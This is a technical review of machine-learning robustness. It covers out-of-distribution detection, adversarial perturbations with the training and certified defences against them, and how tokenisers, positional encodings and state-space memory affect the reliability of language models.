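Li and colleagues argue that better distance-based and confidence-based detectors cannot solve the problem, because neither kind measures whether an input comes from another distribution. A distance score measures how unusual the input's features are, and a confidence score measures how unsure the model is about which known class to choose.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of unfamiliar ones. Ordinary detectors can't be trained this way because the unfamiliar pictures aren't available during training. Even the oracle made errors on difficult test sets, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible because the features of the two groups overlap. They then used the unfamiliar pictures to choose a small set of feature directions for the Mahalanobis distance,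 which measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training data. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so a developer would need to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar picture to expect.

Confidence was sometimes low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that show several known classes got low confidence, and detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures got as much confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 models and three test sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did no better than guessing at recognizing sentence pairs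 from image captions as unfamiliar, with an FPR95 of 95% to 96%.

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- **Training on outliers.** They trained a ResNet-18 to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes, but accuracy on shifted images of known classes fell by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "other" class.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
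- **Measuring uncertainty about the weights.** This kind of uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates. In their experiment with a Bayesian output layer, more training data made detection worse.
- **Scaling up.** Even the largest DINOv2 model had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD.

Modelling the familiar data directly does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A wrong model centred far to the left ranks larger values of x as less familiar and reaches 0.92. The best score depends on the ratio p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x|familiar), and only the denominator can be estimated from familiar data.

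### How far the argument goes

This shows that no detector can be best against every possible kind of unfamiliar input, but "irreducible" is too strong for the measured errors. They are specific to the backbone used, and Li and colleagues' results show that they shrink, though slowly, as models grow. The oracle is also linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate some features that it could not.

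The argument about uncertainty doesn't cover every model either, because it assumes an output layer with a fixed number of weights, which enough data can determine. A Gaussian process can remain uncertain far from its training data no matter how much familiar data it has, so SNGP partly avoids this objection if its features have not collapsed.

Researchers can also find some useful directions without unfamiliar data. Shin and Kim used only training images to find the 16 directions in which each class's features are most active. They measured how unusual an input was along the directions of its predicted class and added this to an existing detector's score. Near-OOD detection improved in all 126 combinations of detector and backbone. On ResNet-50, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.69 for the Mahalanobis distance, but only from 0.78 to 0.81 for ASH. Random directions gave no gain, so the choice of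 directions matters, as Li and colleagues' account suggests.

Faults in a benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Balachandran, 2026), traces an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to such a fault. The benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, although the model and the detector had both learned from them. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. But a check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign that this fault was common. In 19 corrected settings, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The features usually contained the information needed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, as in much of Li and colleagues' work, but the detectors did not locate it.

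Current detectors can be useful for spotting images that are clearly different from the training data, where the best AUROCs on OpenOOD are around 0.95. They are much less reliable for a new breed or a closely related species. A few labelled examples of the inputs a developer expects may help more than another general-purpose score.

### Misleading features also hide unfamiliar inputs

A network that has learned a spurious feature may treat an unfamiliar input as familiar because the input contains that feature. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds to tell waterbirds from land birds. They varied how often the background matched the bird, then tested the network on landscapes without birds and on unrelated images. The table gives the FPR95 of a detector based on the class scores.

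| Background matches the bird | Empty landscapes | Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 59.9% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

Detection became worse even for house numbers, which contain neither the birds nor the backgrounds. On average, the network classified 93.9% of empty water scenes as waterbirds, which suggests that it relied on the background. The results for landscapes had standard deviations of about 12 points across the four runs, so the size of that increase is uncertain. Landscapes were also hard to detect when the background carried no information about the bird, so the spurious correlation can't be the only cause.

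Measuring distance in feature space made unrelated images much easier to detect but helped only slightly with empty landscapes. With a 70% match, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 0.8% on unrelated images, compared with 47.5% for the maximum softmax probability. On empty landscapes, it lowered the average FPR95 from 74.7% to 69.4%.

A backbone that has not been fine-tuned on the biased data may detect unfamiliar inputs better. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 on a strongly biased version of Waterbirds. AUROC for detecting empty landscapes was 0.62 with the maximum softmax probability, 0.90 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.99 with the distance to the nearest training images. Fine-tuning the backbone on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially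 for feature-based methods. Feature collapse could explain this, since a network trained only to separate two kinds of bird can lose the features that show whether there is a bird at all.

Freezing the backbone is not always enough. When the task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA and the unfamiliar pictures showed bald men, the nearest-image distance had an AUROC of only 0.54. Zohrabi and colleagues' own method represents each class by several average feature vectors, with separate ones for training images that a simple classifier gets wrong. These images often lack the usual misleading feature, so the extra averages keep a common background from dominating the class. The method raised AUROC to 0.62, which is still too low to rely on.

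## Does architecture protect against adversarial perturbations?

A network that copes well with sketches, data from new hospitals or unfamiliar animals can still fail completely against an adversary who deliberately searches for errors. Training and size have so far done more to prevent such failures than the choice between convolution and attention. Several designs that seemed robust on their own have failed under stronger tests.

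### Why ordinary training leaves every architecture exposed

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the adversary may change and what they know about the network. In the most common one, the adversary knows all the weights and can change each pixel value by up to ε. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255 of the pixel range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the adversary has changed them.

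A simple example shows why such small changes can do so much damage. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. If each value changes by 4/255, with the direction randomly chosen for each, the effects mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.06. But if an adversary matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects all add up, and the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 24.

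Deep networks often behave almost linearly over very small changes in their input. Convolution and attention both rely on weighted sums of many values, and ordinary training does little to limit the combined effect of small changes, so changing the architecture doesn't remove the problem. For example, both of the ordinarily trained networks that Bai and colleagues compared failed completely under attack.

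### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the adversary part of the training problem. If S is the set of allowed changes δ, adversarial training looks for weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the usual classification loss. In the maximisation inside the brackets, the adversary looks for the change that increases this loss most, and the developer then chooses weights that minimise the resulting loss. In practice, the developer approximates the worst change by taking several small steps along the gradient, keeping the total change within S, and then updates the weights using the altered images.

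Adversarial training needs a good approximation of the worst-case perturbation. When Mądry and colleagues used a single large step to find perturbations, the networks learned to handle the ones it produced but had no robustness to a search with several steps. When trained with several steps, a wide ResNet reached 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on unchanged images was 87.3%, about 8 points below the 95.2% reached with ordinary training.

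The result also depends on what the adversary knows. Under a seven-step search, the network scored 50.0% when the adversary could use the network's weights, and 64.2% when the adversary had to use a separately trained copy.

### Why robust networks may need more capacity

A network that resists perturbations has to assign the same class to every point in a small box around each training image, which can require a more complicated boundary between classes. To test the effect of capacity, Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With adversarial training, the smallest networks assigned the same class to every image, although they could learn the task from ordinary images. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked images fell.

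Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that size can be necessary. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in the input that caused it. A small constant means that small perturbations have small effects. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples with d dimensions and noisy labels, and fits them more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

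(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and ε is how far the model's average squared error falls below it. (This ε is unrelated to the adversary's limit.)

For 10,000 examples with d = 100 dimensions, a model with 10,000 parameters has about one per example. That is normally enough to fit the labels, but the model's Lipschitz constant must be at least about √100 = 10, ignoring the factor ε/σ. Reducing this lower bound to 1 requires 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 parameters. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting it.

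The proof uses a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs and so is unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1. For a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit all the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the bound above.

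The theorem's limit depends on the number of parameters, however they are arranged, so using convolution or attention does not avoid it. The theorem does assume that the weights are not extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this assumption for two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations, including convolutional networks that share weights. The assumption is necessary for three-layer networks, since Bubeck and Sellke found some with huge weights that break the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result in other ways, including to models with several outputs.

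The law's implications for real images are less clear. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that MNIST's 60,000 images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, so a robust model would need about one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. The same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, far more than robustly trained networks had at the time.

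Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The theorem concerns training error and Euclidean distance, while the experiments measured test accuracy with a limit on how much each pixel could change. The theorem also covers only models that fit the noise, so it might not apply when a developer stops training early. And it gives only a minimum size for robustness, so a larger network may still not be robust.

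### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what size and data achieve in practice. They adversarially trained eight convolutional networks (WideResNets) with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. The images came from generative models of varying quality. The results closely followed the formula

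loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted numbers. B and E depend on image quality. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms, but E remains.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these fits to divide computation between model and data. Their network reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above the previous best, and 93.68% accuracy on unchanged images. They also trained a network with 79 million weights that was about 1 point more robust than the previous best network, which had 267 million weights and used the same amount of training computation. The larger network was trained on too little data for its size. A developer with a fixed computation budget can therefore lose robustness by choosing too large a network, even if robustness requires capacity.

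Scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best network. This prediction extends far beyond the measurements, so it is only rough.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. They could not reliably recognise the original object in 727 of them, because the attack had made the image ambiguous or made it look like another class. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Only three people judged the images, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people, but the result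 suggests that 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible goal for this test.

The 2024 result was still the best listed in mid-2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench, the main public ranking, lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the latest from 2024. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10 and a Swin-L transformer first on ImageNet. Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbations are half as large. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 scored 74.7% on 1,000 unchanged photographs, but 52.2% and 49.7% in two adversarial tests.

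The leading models in these rankings differ in size, data and training, so the rankings don't show that one architecture is better. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a small Vision Transformer had 4.3 points higher robust accuracy on ImageNet than a ResNet-50 of similar size. But in Bai and colleagues' comparison, changing the activation function was enough to close a larger gap, so a lead of this size doesn't necessarily come from attention.

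### Choosing a pretrained backbone

Developers with little data usually start from a pretrained backbone and have to choose how to make it robust. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares these choices across 1,440 configurations, covering every combination of 40 pretrained backbones, two losses, three ways of adapting the backbone and six datasets.

The 19 backbone architectures were convolutional networks, transformers, and hybrids that combine convolution with attention. Half the backbones had ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet or its larger versions. The others learned in several supervised stages, from unlabeled images, from images with captions, or from adversarially perturbed images (robust pretraining).

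One of the losses was the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues. The other, TRADES, is

loss = classification loss on x + β × KL(prediction on x, prediction on x + δ)

KL measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ, so TRADES trains a model to classify unchanged images correctly and to keep its predictions similar after an attack. A larger β puts more weight on similarity.

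The researchers adapted the models by full fine-tuning for 50 passes through the data, full fine-tuning for 5 passes, or linear probing for 50 passes. They trained every model against perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value, then tested each one on unchanged images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and accidental changes such as blur and snow. Two of the adversarial kinds used other measures of size, so the tests also covered perturbations that were not used in fine-tuning.

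The table shows the top three configurations with long fine-tuning, then the best medium-sized configuration and the best small one. All five used TRADES. The averages cover all six datasets and five kinds of test.

| Rank among 80 | Backbone | Type | Supervised pretraining on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet, 22,000 classes | 66.0% |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | ImageNet, 12,000 then 1,000 classes | 62.5% |
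| 3 | CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | ImageNet, 12,000 classes | 62.9% |
| 14 | ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | ImageNet, 22,000 then 1,000 classes | 55.0% |
| 18 | CoaT (tiny) | Hybrid | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 52.8% |

(The ranks come from each configuration's position in the 30 separate tests, so they don't always follow the average.)

A convolutional backbone also came first on each of the six datasets. On two of them, the best configuration scored above 80% on every kind of test. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid backbones most, while the two losses did about equally well for transformers.

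With long fine-tuning, the best backbone with robust pretraining ranked ninth, but with only five passes or with linear probing, the top three backbones all had robust pretraining. One likely reason is that linear probing can't change the features, so an output layer on a sensitive backbone has little chance of becoming robust. Limited fine-tuning was much less effective overall, though, with a best average of about 41% for five passes and 43% for linear probing.

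ConvNeXt-B was the only convolutional architecture among the large backbones, so its lead over three transformers may reflect its particular design rather than a general advantage of convolution. The top-ranked ConvNeXt-B was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet dataset, whereas all five backbones with robust pretraining used the 1,000-class version. Having less pretraining data could partly explain why those five ranked lower after long fine-tuning. Among the small backbones, hybrids seemed to do best, but the study lists EdgeNeXt, one of the leading designs, as convolutional in one place and as a hybrid in another.

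The largest backbones had about 90 million weights, and all six datasets were small. Five contained ordinary photographs of subjects such as flowers, pets and aircraft, and one contained satellite images. The results suggest that a developer with a similar task should first try ConvNeXt with TRADES and long fine-tuning, or a robustly pretrained backbone if computation is scarce. The results are weak evidence about models with billions of weights, and the researchers expect that transformers might do better at that scale.

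### Do features that share directions cause vulnerability?

Adversarial vulnerability may also come from how a network represents features. When a network needs to store more features than a layer has dimensions, it can let features share directions, which is called superposition. This works well if few features are active at once, but reading one feature also picks up part of the others.

Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so a reading of the first feature also includes −0.5 times each of the other two. An adversary who raises the first feature by ε and lowers each of the other two by ε changes the reading by 2ε. Without the overlap, the reading would change by only ε. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, the same strategy can change its reading by 11ε.

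*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the idea in small artificial models by varying how often features were active, which changed how many features the models packed into each dimension. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dropped sharply when the models stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an adversary has fewer overlaps to combine.

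Evidence from larger networks is less direct. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the experiments to Vision Transformers and concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary. The linear classifier with 150,528 inputs supports this caution, because it is easy to attack although it computes only one feature. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an indirect measure of features per dimension. Adversarial training lowered this measure, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also changes much else in a network, so it could reduce superposition and vulnerability through separate effects.

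If superposition is an important cause of adversarial vulnerability, wider layers should help by providing more dimensions for representing features. This would fit the evidence on capacity, although larger networks could also be more robust for the reason Bubeck and Sellke give.

### An architectural defence that failed

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) presented a design that seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. They gave a ResNet-152 several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 and with random noise added. They also trained classifiers on the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changed the final layer's prediction from dog to car often left dog-like features in earlier layers. A voting rule then combined the predictions so that no single layer dominated.

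Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to that of the best adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they reported about 48%, which was about 5 points above the best. They reported 78% and 51% after adding some adversarial training. They also took it as a sign of robustness that the changes needed to mislead the network often looked meaningful to people.

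In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then trained the design with the published code and tested it with attacks adapted to it.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks (AutoAttack) | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to the design | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The standard attacks had missed most of the errors because the design made them harder to find without removing them. A good score against those attacks therefore meant little. The test used only 100 images per dataset, but the drops of 51 and 34 points are too large for sampling error to explain. Zhang and colleagues could not test the largest models from the original work, which were not public, or the versions with adversarial training.

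An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes beyond the limit of 8/255. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that some changes had reached 160/255 and argued that the design kept some robustness within the proper limit. Zhang and colleagues fixed the bug, and the corrected results in the table show that some robustness did remain, but far less than originally claimed. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the mistake.

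They also point out that almost all earlier defences of this kind failed in the same way, with adversarial training as the main exception. New components therefore need independent testing, even when their developers have used standard attacks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that adding a component to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised its combined robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points. The gain is plausible because adversarial training provides most of the robustness, but the developers measured it themselves.

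### Architectures with a guarantee

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe. Some architectures avoid this problem by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the network, so L is at most 1. Designers usually enforce this by restricting the weight matrices. SNGP also restricts them, but the purpose in these architectures is to keep the outputs for similar inputs close together.

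The limit allows a simple guarantee. If an input changes by a Euclidean distance r, the vector of class scores moves by at most L × r, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 × L × r. The predicted class therefore can't change while

r < (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

If the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the prediction is safe against every input change shorter than 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this guarantee requires only one run of the network and no search for attacks.

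Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee that covers the whole allowed change. *LiST* (2026) notes that the true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy measured under attack. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not improve the guarantee, because it would also multiply L by ten.

The guarantee reduces accuracy because a network that can't react strongly to small changes also has difficulty separating similar images from different classes. If pictures of a wolf and a dog are a distance of 1 apart, no classifier can guarantee correct answers within a radius larger than 0.5 around both. The main criticism of these networks has been their low accuracy on large datasets such as ImageNet.

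Larger networks reduce the loss of accuracy, as Bubeck and Sellke's theorem suggests they should. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to billions of weights and reports certified accuracy on ImageNet 8% above earlier work for changes of length 1, and 3% above it for changes of length 36/255. On a subset of 400 classes, both deeper and wider versions did better.

These lengths are still small compared with the changes in the usual tests. Shifting every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a change of Euclidean length √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6, so a guarantee for length 1 doesn't cover it. For now, developers can either prove resistance to smaller changes or use adversarial training to resist larger ones without a proof.

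## Are newer language models and agents more reliable?

Language models also fail on changed inputs, such as misspelt questions or documents longer than any in their training data. Researchers can trace some of these failures to single design choices by changing only how a model splits text, records word order or stores information about earlier words. Tests of finished chatbots and agents cover more of what users care about, but newer systems differ from older ones in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference affected reliability.

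### Misspelt and noisy text

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Common words therefore end up as single tokens. A typing error can break such a word into pieces that rarely occur together in the training data. In a byte-level model, which doesn't merge bytes into tokens, the same error changes only a byte or two, but the model has to process much longer sequences.

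To measure the effect of the tokeniser alone, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models with the same architecture, the same mix of training text and matching starting weights. Each had about a billion weights, not counting those tied to the vocabulary. The researchers chose simple questions that most of the models answered correctly, and native speakers of five languages then altered them with spelling mistakes, missing accents and other realistic changes. The measure is

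relative drop = (original accuracy − altered accuracy) / original accuracy

Across the 14 models, the average relative drop in accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 (a fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.25). The byte-level model's drop was 0.22, only slightly better than the overall average of 0.24. It did best on English spelling and grammar errors, with a drop of 0.04 against an average of 0.11. On English noise, such as typos and scanning errors, it was close to average (0.14 against 0.15).

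The most robust tokeniser is TokenMonster, which isn't byte-level. It limits how many ways a word can be split, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its result. The average drop for letters in decorative Unicode styles was 0.53, but one tokeniser had a drop of only 0.11 because it converts them to plain letters first.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser affects robustness more than model size does. With one tokeniser, the drop was 0.26 for models with 300 million and 1 billion weights, and 0.22 for the model with 7 billion. But size still matters, because going from 1 billion to 7 billion weights helped as much as replacing that tokeniser with the byte-level one.

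A model can also learn where to divide the text. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, which compares the representations of neighbouring bytes to decide where one chunk ends and the next begins. The main network then processes the shorter sequence of chunks. The researchers trained H-Net and several alternatives on the same clean text with the same amount of computation. They then tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage and guessing gives 25%. They also used noisy versions of the test, which dropped or repeated letters, added spaces or changed the capitalisation.

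| Model | Size class | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE transformer | 760 million | 54.5% | 30.9% |
| Plain byte-level transformer | 760 million | 40.5% | 30.7% |
| Plain byte-level Mamba | 760 million | 42.0% | 30.9% |
| H-Net, two stages | 760 million | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| BPE transformer | 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 32.3% |
| H-Net, two stages | 1.3 billion | 62.2% | 40.9% |

Noise reduced the accuracy of the plain byte-level models less than that of the BPE transformer, but only because they were less accurate on clean text. They were no more accurate than the BPE transformer on noisy text. H-Net was more accurate than the BPE transformer on both clean and noisy text, and the larger version kept 43% of its above-chance accuracy on noisy text, compared with 22% for the BPE transformer.

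Most of H-Net's advantage on noisy text comes from text with altered capitalisation. The larger version led by 18.7 points on all-caps text and 16.1 points on text with random capitals. It led by only 4.0 points when letters were missing and 4.5 when they were repeated, and was slightly behind on text with added spaces. A BPE vocabulary usually has different tokens for "house" and "HOUSE", so capitals change the model's input much more than they change what a person reads. H-Net also uses Mamba layers to process the bytes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chunking.

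Grouping text into chunks makes language models worse at tasks that involve single letters, such as inserting a character into a word. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models with about 400 million weights on four billion words, then trained them on examples of such tasks. A pure byte-level model averaged 76.6%, models that grouped bytes into words averaged 54.9% to 71.5%, and a model with an ordinary tokeniser averaged 39.7%.

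Tests on smaller versions helped identify the cause. A model that processed words in 10 of its 12 layers scored 0.1%. Letting attention work on bytes in those layers raised the score to 44.0%, while doing the same for the feed-forward layers, the other main component, raised it to only 2.6%. However, at the larger size, the model with an ordinary tokeniser trained 3.2 times as fast as the pure byte-level model. These models divided text at spaces, so H-Net's learned chunks might do better.

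Ordinary noise may be a minor problem for large models. *LiteToken* (2026) reports that altered words in questions lowered answer scores by 1.78% for Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% for Qwen-3-32B. These models still use BPE, but they are much larger than the ones in the controlled experiments and were trained on far more text.

### Texts longer than those in training

Self-attention compares tokens by content, so a transformer needs another way to represent their order. Most current language models use rotary encoding, which treats the numbers in each query and key vector as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the result then depends on their contents and on the distance between them:

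score = q_i · R(j − i) k_j / √d

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors of length d, and R(j − i) rotates each pair of coordinates by its own speed times the distance j − i. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. With d = 64 and the usual settings, the slowest pair rotates by about 0.000133 radians per token. Training on texts of 2,048 tokens never produces an angle above about 16° for this pair, but a text of 4,096 tokens produces angles of up to 31°. A longer text is therefore an out-of-support shift, even if all its words appeared in training.

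ALiBi, another position encoding, lowers attention scores more for more distant tokens, which favours recent ones. The T5 model adds a learned number to the score for each distance and uses the same number for all distances above a threshold, so distances not seen in training still get a learned value. A model with no position encoding still gets some information about order because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if the token at position i attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token gets a weight of 1/i, which reveals the value of i.

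*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers of about 107 million weights that differed only in their position encoding. The ten tasks included copying, sorting and addition. For most tasks, the training examples had lengths up to 20 and the test examples had lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on lengths seen in training. On longer inputs, models with no position encoding and models with T5's encoding generally did best, ALiBi came in the middle, and rotary encoding did poorly.

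This ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), ALiBi worked best on longer inputs and models without positional encoding generally did worse than it, though rotary encoding again did poorly. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained on long examples of a related task carried the skill over to the main task better with rotary encoding than with no encoding.

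Leaving out positional encoding also makes a general language model harder to train, as Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. At the start of training, all token vectors are small and nearly alike. Without an encoding, each token then attends almost equally to everything before it, and the gradients that would train it to prefer certain positions are very small. If the text repeats a single token, these gradients are exactly zero. Rotary encoding distinguishes positions from the start.

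Developers often try to make a rotary model handle longer texts by slowing its rotations. If a text is twice as long as those in training, halving the slowest speeds keeps the angles within the range seen in training. Gelberg and colleagues found that one popular method of this kind, YaRN, kept the model's word predictions about as good as before but did not help it find a fact placed far back in the text. The model behaved much as if the earlier part of the text had been cut off. They explain that attention uses the slow rotations mainly to match tokens by meaning, so changing their speeds disturbs the matching, especially over long distances.

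Gelberg and colleagues train a model with rotary position encoding, remove the encoding, and continue training briefly at the original text length. In one experiment, they removed the encoding after 14,000 of 16,000 training steps. The resulting model matched a rotary model on texts of ordinary length and predicted text better than a model trained entirely without position encoding. They also report that such models can retrieve facts from texts twice as long as those in training. If others confirm this, developers could use position encoding temporarily during training and avoid much of the drop in performance on longer texts.

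### A memory of fixed size

As a state-space model, Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size, which limits how much text it can copy exactly. Suppose the summary holds b bits and the vocabulary has V tokens. There are Vⁿ different texts of n tokens, and the model can copy all of them only if each one produces a different summary. This requires

n × log₂ V ≤ b

With 65,536 possible tokens, each token carries 16 bits, so a 16,000-bit summary can't guarantee exact copies of texts longer than 1,000 tokens. Predictable text is easier to copy because the model can fill in much of it without storing it. A transformer avoids this particular limit because its memory grows with the text.

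Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* that several groups, including Jelassi and colleagues, reported in 2024 that Mamba has difficulty with retrieval or long contexts. (Li's group here is different from the one that criticised out-of-distribution detectors.) But forgetting can also be useful. Other studies found that Mamba did better than transformers of similar size when the context contained many corrupted examples, and Li and colleagues set out to explain why.

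They studied prompts that contain labelled examples followed by a new case to classify. Some of the examples also contain an outlier, such as the phrase "James Bond" inserted into a film review, and their labels may be wrong. In a one-layer Mamba, the influence of example i depends on its similarity to the new case and on a weight:

weight of example i = g_i × (1 − g_(i+1)) × (1 − g_(i+2)) × …

The network computes each g, a number between 0 and 1, from a single item in the prompt. An item's weight is proportional to its own g multiplied by 1 − g for every later item. Suppose two clean examples have g = 0.5 and a corrupted one between them has g = 0.01. Leaving out a factor common to all three, their weights in order are 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and 0.5. The corrupted example has almost no influence, and the later clean example counts twice as much as the earlier one.

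Setting every weight to 1 turns this network into a simplified transformer with linear attention, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weights. Li and colleagues trained both on prompts in which 60% of the examples were corrupted. Mamba's error stayed below 1% when nearly 80% of the test examples were corrupted, while the transformer's error was large when more than 50% were. On real film reviews, with slightly larger networks and 75% of the examples corrupted, the gap was smaller. Mamba scored 73.9% and the transformer 70.0% when the corrupted examples were in random positions. Mamba's lead fell to 2.1 points when they came last, because Mamba gives the most weight to recent examples.

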